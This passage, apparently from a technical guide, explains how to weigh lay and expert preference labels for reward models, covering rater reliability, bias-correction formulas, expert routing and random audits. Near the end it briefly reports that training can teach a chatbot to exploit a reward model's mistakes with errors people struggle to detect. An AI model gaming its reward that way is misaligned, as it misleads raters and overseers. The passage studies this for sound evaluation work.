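The developer also has to have thought of measuring the cue. Terms for length and confident tone, for example, don't correct for labellers' belief in the valve theory of thermostats. The developer could add a cue that marks whether an answer recommends setting the thermostat above the target temperature. But if the developer already knows about the misconception, it may be simpler to send those questions to heating engineers.

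### Reliability by subject

People are rarely equally good at everything, so Daniels-Koch and Freedman make a teacher's reliability depend on the options being compared. In the Bradley-Terry formula, αₖ becomes αₖ(x), which might be high when question x is about boilers and close to zero when it is about bus routes.

Besides training the simulated walking figure described earlier, they trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. The mean final reward was 396 when teachers were chosen at random and 756 when the most reliable teacher judged each comparison, although results varied widely between runs.

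Some comparisons fell between the teachers' specialities, so no teacher could judge them well. Asking teachers to compare similar options reduced this problem for the walking figure and raised the mean reward from 890 to 950. On the pole task, the same change lowered the reward from 756 to 580, possibly because the program learned little from comparisons of very similar options. Comparisons of AI answers can also fall between specialities. If one answer recommends a new boiler and the other explains how to claim a housing grant, neither a heating engineer nor a benefits adviser can judge the pair alone.

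With real people, a developer has to estimate each rater's reliability in each subject, and a simple way is to use a grid with a row for each rater and a column for each subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested such a grid with three simulated raters, each right 90% of the time on one set of quiz questions and 10% of the time on the other two. Their largest model reached 61.4% accuracy when it learned the grid, 54.9% when trained without using who gave each label, and 64.8% when trained on the correct answers.

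Dividing the seed questions by subject leaves few for each cell of the grid. The developer can compensate by pulling each estimate towards the rater's overall accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (right answers in the subject + 10 × overall accuracy) / (questions in the subject + 10)

A rater who is right 65% of the time overall and answers five out of five heating questions correctly gets an estimate of 77% for heating. After 30 out of 30, the estimate rises to 91%. Both estimates give the overall rate the same weight as 10 heating answers. The number 10 is a judgement about how much a rater's skill varies between subjects, and a smaller number suits raters with narrow specialities.

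The subjects also have to be narrow enough that raters are about equally reliable across the questions in each one. In the thermostat example, the lay raters are right on 40% of heating questions, but that figure combines eight questions they always get right with 12 they always get wrong. Reading a sample of disagreements can suggest a better way to divide the questions. For local questions, the subject might be a neighbourhood or a time of day, because someone who knows a street during the day may never have seen it at night.

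Reliability can also change over time. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes a label as depending on the rater, the question and the moment, since people tire during a long session. Spreading seed questions through the session would reveal this. Herde and colleagues also allow a rater to answer "I have no idea", which is more useful to a developer than a guess.

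### When the model gets a vote

A language model knows a good deal before preference training begins, and some methods use that knowledge to judge the raters. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each rater reports the true preference with some fixed probability. During training, their program estimates the probability that each label is correct:

P(label correct) = mη / (mη + (1 − m)(1 − η))

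Here η is the rater's estimated reliability and m is the model's own probability that the chosen answer is better. If m is 20%, a label from a rater with 65% reliability has a 32% chance of being correct, so the program trains mostly on the opposite preference. If the rater's reliability is 90%, the same label has a 69% chance of being correct, and the program trains mostly on the rater's preference.

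This helps when the model is right and a careless rater is wrong, but it also lets the model's estimate override an expert's label. Under this formula, if the model gives the expert's choice a 5% chance of being better, an expert with a reliability of 90% has only a 32% chance of being correct. A model that has already learned to prefer long or confident answers would discount the labels that could correct it. Cao and colleagues did not see this failure in their tests, but they warn that the method could fail if it starts with a badly misaligned model.

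*REALM* uses the model's predictions in a similar way, but assumes that an unreliable rater guesses at random instead of reversing the true answer. In one simulated test with two-choice questions, an expert who was right 90% of the time was outnumbered by raters who were each right only 10% of the time. With two unreliable raters, REALM reached 65.2% accuracy, so it was not simply following the majority. Accuracy fell to 54.3% with four and 43.6% with nine. The model's prior knowledge probably helped it favour the expert until there were too many wrong labels.

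A model's training data may explain how a thermostat works, so its labels could support the engineers against the valve theory. The data is much less likely to show which underpass flooded last winter, so the model's labels on that question would add little to the residents' labels.

### Tests with real and simulated raters

Researchers program how simulated raters behave, so a method can look good simply because it makes the same assumptions as the simulation. Real raters are a harder test, but researchers cannot know for certain which of them were reliable.

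| Method | How it describes an unreliable rater | Tests with real raters | Tests with simulated raters or added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Guesses at random | Four sets of labelled texts, not preference pairs | Five sets of quiz questions |
| Cao and colleagues | Sometimes reports the opposite preference | MultiPref | Preference data with errors added at known rates |
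| Huang and colleagues | Has a personal confusion matrix | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | None |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Has a weight that can be zero or negative | None | Artificial data and simulated robots |

Ghiasvand and colleagues have the clearest results with real people, because their test items had trusted answers. In one dataset, crowdworkers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. A model trained with *REALM* reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% using Dawid-Skene labels, 84.9% using majority votes and 96.3% using the trusted labels. However, they built the rater pool from the 150 workers who agreed most with the trusted labels and the 150 who agreed least, so the differences in reliability were unusually large and easier for a method to detect. On an emotion dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, *REALM* made almost no difference.

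Reliability may also be harder to estimate from preference labels than from most of these tasks, because a choice between two answers reveals less about a rater than a choice among four or five. In one simulation with two choices, *REALM* estimated the reliability of a rater who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28. It still ranked the raters correctly, so such estimates are better for ranking raters than for measuring their accuracy.

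Cao and colleagues tested their method on real preference labels from MultiPref. They count 227 rater identities in its training data, although another description of the dataset gives 189 people. They trained two small language models on the data and had an AI judge compare the models' answers with reference answers, adjusting for length. Their method raised one model's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and the other's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Huang and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene method on the same dataset, then gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. One of their models improved from 35.6% to 38.3%.

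These gains may not have come from identifying the better raters. Cao and colleagues saw a larger gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, on a different dataset with no rater identities, where the program treated all the labels as one person's. Huang and colleagues also saw gains on HelpSteer2, which lacks rater identities, so they treated everyone listed first on an item as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They think these stand-ins capture real differences in labelling behaviour. But much of the benefit may come from avoiding doubtful labels, whoever gave them. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues' method classified 29% of comparisons as ties and left them out of training, compared with 12% under an equal vote.

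Both MultiPref tests also relied on AI judges. Jha found that three AI judges agreed more often with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, so a higher win rate could mean that a model had come to match lay preferences more closely. A developer who uses either method on MultiPref should check whether it rates the experts as more reliable than the crowdworkers, and read the items where its label differs from the experts' labels.

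Giving extra weight to labels that raters agree on can increase the effect of a shared misconception. Huang and colleagues measure agreement on a scale from 0, for an even split, to 1, for a unanimous choice. If all raters have equal weight, an eight-to-two vote scores 0.28. In the thermostat example, scoring the raters against the majority gives each lay rater a reliability of 1 and each engineer 0.4. Weighting the votes by these reliabilities raises the score to 0.56, so the 12 wrong answers would influence the reward model more than they would if all raters had equal weight.

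In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, their method reversed the labels of a rater who consistently opposed the truth by giving that rater a strongly negative weight. A rater who opposed the truth only part of the time got a weight close to zero or slightly positive. Most misconceptions affect only some questions, so ignoring a rater who holds one is usually more sensible than reversing all their labels. When the researchers used the method to train simulated robots with one adversarial rater in four, it worked far better than training that weighted all raters equally. They did not test the robots with an adversarial majority.

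### When a minority knows the answer

Asking raters to predict each other's answers is one way to find a knowledgeable minority without an answer key. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule, in which each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if another answer gets more votes.

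Suppose eight lay raters say that a thermostat setting of 28°C warms a room faster than 20°C, and expect 90% of people to agree. Two engineers say it does not, but they know the misconception is common and expect 70% of people to hold it. On average, the ten raters predict that 86% of people will choose the wrong answer and 14% will choose the engineers' answer. The engineers' answer gets 20% of the votes, more than predicted, so the rule selects it.

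The rule works here because the engineers know what lay raters believe, while the lay raters do not expect the engineers to disagree. It would fail if the engineers assumed that most people understood thermostats. It can also favour a small group with an eccentric belief. Suppose two of ten people hold a false theory and know that 80% of the group rejects it, while the other eight expect 95% to reject it. The average prediction is that 92% reject the theory, but only 80% do, so the false theory is surprisingly popular.

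The predictions take extra time, so the rule makes most sense when the developer suspects a common misconception but has no measured outcome. It suits questions of fact, such as whether a setting heats a room faster or a path floods in winter. On a matter of taste, an answer can be more popular than people expected without being better.

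## Combining a few expert labels with many lay ones and checking the result

Reliability weights are meant to improve each label. A developer can also leave the lay labels as they are and have experts label a small random sample to measure how far off the lay labels are on average.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know whether heating specialists prefer answers that are short and firm (style A) or answers that explain their reasoning (style B). Lay raters choose style A on 58% of 10,000 items. On another 400 items drawn at random from the same source, lay raters choose style A 57% of the time and specialists 49%.

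If the developer treats the lay labels as a stand-in for specialists' opinions, the answer is 58% with a margin of error of only 1 percentage point, which looks precise but is probably wrong. The specialists' labels alone give 49%, with a margin of about 5 points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources:

corrected average = lay average on the 10,000 items + (expert average − lay average on the 400 shared items)

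The result is 58% + (49% − 57%) = 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the method for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few trusted measurements, but the arithmetic works equally well with lay labels. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator.

The standard error depends on how often the pools disagree. Suppose they disagree on 48 of the 400 shared items, or 12%. Lay raters choose A and specialists B on 40 of these, and the reverse happens on 8. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the expert-minus-lay difference has a mean of −0.08 and a variance of 0.12 − 0.08², or about 0.114. The lay labels have a variance of 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. The standard error is therefore:

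√(0.114 / 400 + 0.244 / 10,000) = 1.8 percentage points

The 400 expert labels alone have a standard error of 2.5 points. The developer would need about 810 expert labels to reach 1.8 points without the lay labels.

If the pools disagree on 25% of items, the gain vanishes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by letting the lay labels count for less when they predict the expert labels poorly:

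tuned average = expert average + λ × (lay average on the 10,000 items − lay average on the 400)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the lay labels. For an average, the best λ is the covariance between the expert and lay labels, divided by the variance of the lay labels times (1 + 400/10,000). When expert and lay labels disagree 25% of the time, λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 49.5%.

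| Pools disagree on | Standard error, experts alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of items | 2.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 12% of items | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 25% of items | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |

Lay raters favour style A by the same 8 points in every row. The correction is most precise in the first row, where all the disagreements go in one direction. It works well for a steady bias but poorly for errors that go both ways.

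Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested the tuned version on several real datasets, including one with 1,596 records of deforestation in the Amazon. When a large share of the records had trusted labels, the plain correction did worse than using those labels alone, and the tuned version did better than both.

The method assumes that the 400 shared items are a random sample of the same kind of item as the 10,000, and that the developer recruits lay raters for both sets by the same rule. If there are only a few specialists, the developer should resample raters as well as items to estimate the margin of error, as in a side-by-side study. A correction for heating does not carry over to recipes, and if the 400 items are spread evenly over eight subjects, each subject has only 50 shared items and a standard error of nearly 5 points, even at 12% disagreement.

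### Why the correction does not repair training labels

A company can use the corrected figure of 50% to decide whether to write in style A, but not to find which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. This matters for training a reward model, which learns from the individual labels.

Suppose the developer tried to fix the dataset by switching 800 of the 5,800 labels for A to B at random, which would bring the average down to 50%. In the shared sample, specialists agreed with about 82% of the lay choices for A, so the switch would correct only about 140 labels and make about 660 others wrong by the specialists' judgement.

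A more careful developer could train on probabilities, treating each lay choice of A as 82% likely to match a specialist's. But this applies the same 82% to questions about boilers and curtains. To improve individual labels, experts have to review individual items, and the developer has to decide which ones.

### What expert labels cost

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, offered experts $250 an hour to check AI answers about images, in mathematics, 30 college subjects and general topics. Three people judged each item. In Xu, Song and colleagues' study of long answers, specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. At $250 an hour, a label that took that long would cost $62.50 to $125, and three would cost up to $375.

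Lay labels can cost far less than expert ones. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) spent about $4,000 to have 1,000 people each judge 20 pairs of online comments, or about 20 cents per pair. Comments are quicker to judge than heating advice, so this is a low estimate for most preference datasets.

Whether lay labels are worth buying just to make an expert average more precise depends on label prices and how often the two pools disagree. In the example with 12% disagreement, the 10,400 lay labels would cost about $2,100 at 20 cents each and replace about 410 expert labels, worth over $25,000. If lay labels cost a dollar each and the pools disagreed on 25% of items, the same labels would cost about $10,400 and replace only about $8,000 of expert work. The developer also doesn't need all 10,000, since with 4,000 lay labels and 12% disagreement, the standard error of the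 plain correction would rise only from 1.8 to 1.9 points.

Raters with local experience may cost much less than $250 an hour, because knowing things like which underpass floods doesn't require a scarce professional skill. The students who rated streets in Guanajuato were unpaid.

Better tools for ordinary annotators may also make some expert labels unnecessary. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators check preference data under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The average benchmark score rose from 71.0 for the starting model to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and what a good answer needs, and to 74.2 when they followed a detailed procedure with search engines and AI assistants. The three sets already differed in quality by up to 0.6 points before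 the checking, which could explain the first gain but not the last. The experiment varied only the tools, so it doesn't show how specialists would have compared.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues for spending the money on experts, because existing reward models often already outperform non-expert raters and so only the highest-quality labels can improve them. This is plausible for subjects that a model's training data covers well, but less so for recent events such as last winter's floods, or for questions on which the user is the authority.

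### Choosing which items experts see

The simplest rule is to send whole subjects to experts. A side-by-side labelling study gives the reversal rate for each subject, and where that rate is high, the developer can send heating questions to engineers and footpath questions to residents. This rule catches mistakes that all the lay raters share, because it doesn't depend on how they voted. But unless the developer defines the subjects narrowly, they will pay experts to label many easy items.

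Another common rule is to consult an expert whenever lay raters disagree. This works for questions that divide them and fails for widespread misconceptions. Suppose three independent lay raters label each item:

| Share of lay raters who are misled | All three wrong | Split, so an expert sees it | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| 60% | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% | 0.1% |

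If 90% of lay raters believe a thermostat works like a tap, nearly three-quarters of the items that depend on this belief never reach an engineer. The expert budget goes to items that are hard for ordinary reasons or where either choice is fine.

A developer can also train a program, called a router, to assign each item to a labeller. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one for online shopping data that chooses between a cheap AI model and a more expensive one that reasons before answering. The router learns from items with trusted human labels to predict how likely each model is to be right. It picks the more expensive model only if the predicted reduction in error is worth the price.

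The same calculation could decide between lay raters and experts, although the paper did not test this. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 20 percentage points. On a thermostat question, the router predicts that a specialist is right 90% of the time and a lay majority 30%, a gain of 60 points, so a specialist labels it. On a question about which answer is easier to follow, the predictions are 80% and 75%, a gain of 5 points, so lay raters label it. Unlike a rule based on disagreement, this router can send an engineer an item that lay raters agree on. It can do so only if its training examples include the raters' misconception, so examples about thermostats would not help it route questions about underpasses.

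Liu, Zeng and colleagues use known errors more directly. They test the current reward model on pairs that people have carefully checked, then search a large unchecked collection for similar pairs. If the model gets a pair wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar ones. If it gets the pair right, they retrieve up to four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. They had AI models label the new pairs, but a developer could send them to specialists instead. An expert's correction on one boiler question would then send other boiler questions to specialists, even if lay raters had agreed on them.

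Any router will miss some mistakes. *ACT as Human* (2025) had GPT-4o criticise its own labels on six datasets so that people could review the doubtful ones. Even when the number of reviews equalled the number of wrong labels, the models trained on the result fell short, because the critic missed some errors. Adding a 10% buffer to the review budget nearly closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two. The reviewers were checking an AI model's mistakes, and mistakes that come from lay raters' shared beliefs may be harder to spot.

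### Adding a random audit

Whatever rule the developer uses, experts should also label a random sample of items without seeing the lay raters' verdicts. Otherwise nobody will find the errors that the rule misses.

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives a formula for mixing the two. Each item's chance of going to an expert is:

τ × (chance based on uncertainty) + (1 − τ) × (budget / number of items)

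Suppose lay raters split on 2,000 of 10,000 items and agree on the other 8,000, and experts can label 400. If a developer chooses items only by disagreement, each split item has a 20% chance of getting an expert label and each unanimous item has none. With τ at 0.5, those chances become 12% and 2%, so experts label about 240 split items and 160 unanimous ones.

If lay raters are unanimously wrong on 5% of those 8,000 items, there are 400 errors, and an audit of 160 items will find about eight of them, give or take three. Eight is enough to show the problem exists and to start looking for similar items. If the audit finds none, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.9%, or 150 items. An audit of only 20 items from one subject that finds no errors rules out only rates above 14%.

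Items that a router picks are not a random sample, so the developer can't use them directly to correct the lay average. Suppose 20% of items are split, and lay raters favour style A by 20 points more than experts on those items and by 5 points more on unanimous ones. The overall gap is 8 points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). A developer who measured the gap on split items alone would correct the lay average from 58% to 38% instead of 50%.

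To correct for selecting split items more often, the developer divides each expert-minus-lay difference by that item's chance of selection. A unanimous item with a 2% chance then stands for 50 items, and a split item with a 12% chance for about eight. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows that a developer can favour uncertain items and still calculate valid margins of error, often with far fewer labels than random sampling needs.

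The saving depends on how well the measure of uncertainty predicts errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor measures make the estimates noisier and their margins of error wider. Disagreement between lay raters is a poor measure when they share a misconception, because they then agree on wrong answers, and the few such errors that experts find count 50 times each. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès use a program that learns from the data how to turn uncertainty scores into chances of selection, with the aim of making the estimate as precise as possible. Without such a program, a developer who suspects shared errors should choose a lower τ and audit more items at random.

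### Training on one pool and testing with the other

A reward model trained on lay labels may do well on new labels from the same pool because it has learned that pool's mistakes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes this point about reward models trained on labels from a weaker AI model. A test on held-out data from the same source shows whether the model learned that source's preferences, but finding out whether those preferences are useful for other data requires testing the model on that data.

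A developer with enough expert labels can train two copies of the same model, one on each pool's labels for the same items, and test both on labels that neither has seen. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Training labels | Matches held-out lay labels | Matches held-out expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lay | 70% | 60% |
| Expert | 64% | 68% |

The useful comparison is down each column, between two models tested on the same labels. The expert-trained model does 8 points better on the experts' labels, so the choice of training pool matters. Comparing the lay-trained model's 70% and 60% is less informative because one pool's labels may be noisier, as the local students' ratings of Mexican streets were. The two training sets must also be the same size, or the lay-trained model may do better only because it had more labels.

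Distinguishing the 8-point gap from chance takes a reasonably large test set. If the two models disagree on 30% of 500 test items, the gap means one model is right on 95 of those 150 items and the other on 55, a split that would rarely occur by chance. With 100 test items, the same gap could easily occur by chance.

Overall accuracy also understates the problem. If the lay and expert pools disagree on 12% of items, a model that copies every lay label still matches 88% of the expert labels, but it matches none on the items where the pools disagree. The developer should therefore report accuracy on those items separately and collect more of them for the test.

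Complete experiments of this kind, with lay and specialist labels on the same AI answers, are hard to find. *ModelCitizens* comes closest. It trained models on labels from both group members and outsiders, but tested them only against members' labels. The labels also recorded toxicity rather than a choice between two answers.

Lerner and colleagues compared demographic groups rather than lay raters and experts. Their 1,000 participants judged whether it would be unfair to delete one of two similar comments but keep the other. The researchers trained classifiers on different groups' labels and tested them across groups. A classifier trained on a group's own labels usually predicted that group's answers no better than classifiers trained on other groups' labels. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever labels the classifier was trained on. Yet the groups'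 answers differed significantly, so testing across pools can miss real differences between them. One possible reason is that most of the labels were the same, which left the classifiers little room to differ.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional's edited version. Their test set of 4,729 comparisons combined four sets of expert labels with one set of crowd labels, which made up 41% of the total. The best model was right 74% of the time, while general-purpose chatbots did little better than guessing. A model that was right on 85% of the expert comparisons and 58% of the crowd comparisons would also score 74% overall, so the combined score can hide a large gap. The crowd set also contained different kinds of text, so even a clear gap might come from the texts rather than the raters.

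*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes hiring a second pool of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, to see whether the model suited them too. They came from the same suppliers as the first group but had not taken its screening test. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the original group. Checking with a second pool guards against a model that suits only the people who produced its training data, but not against a misconception common to both groups.

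### Testing the finished system

Results need to be broken down by subject, because models with the same overall score can differ widely on particular subjects. In Yasunaga and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two AI models from 2024, each picked the better answer 72% of the time overall. On coding, Claude scored 65% and Gemini 56%, but on avoiding social bias, Claude scored 77% and Gemini 94%.

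A good score on one public test is not enough either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as reward models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used test, rose from about 80 to over 90, their scores on seven other tests did not consistently improve. Replacing the experts with an AI judge is also risky, because all three judges Jha tested leaned towards crowdworkers' labels.

Experts should also judge the chatbot's own answers after training, because training can teach it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* cites evidence that this kind of training can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect, so lay raters may approve of answers because they miss the errors. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used their reward model to score AI-written revisions and had nine experienced writers judge the same revisions. The writers' preferences matched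 the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than one point.

Where someone can measure the outcome, the developer should also test the reward model against it. For heating advice, a technician could record how long each setting takes to warm a room and how much fuel it uses, for several named systems. The developer then writes pairs of answers that differ only in the recommended setting and checks whether the reward model scores the better one higher. If it does so in 80% of 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a model that has learned the valve theory. For walking routes, the developer could use a council's record of flooded paths in the same way.

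A specialist still needs to check the explanation when an answer's outcome is correct, because the reasoning may be flawed. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts read AI responses with correct final answers to college-level and mathematics questions, and the experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them. Likewise, an answer can correctly recommend 20°C but give the false reason that "boilers explode above 25°C".

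Measurements may also show that the experts were wrong, for example about a heat pump that warms the last two degrees faster at a higher setting. The developer should then replace the affected expert labels and recalculate any average that used them, because correcting lay averages with expert labels moves them towards those labels even when the labels are wrong.
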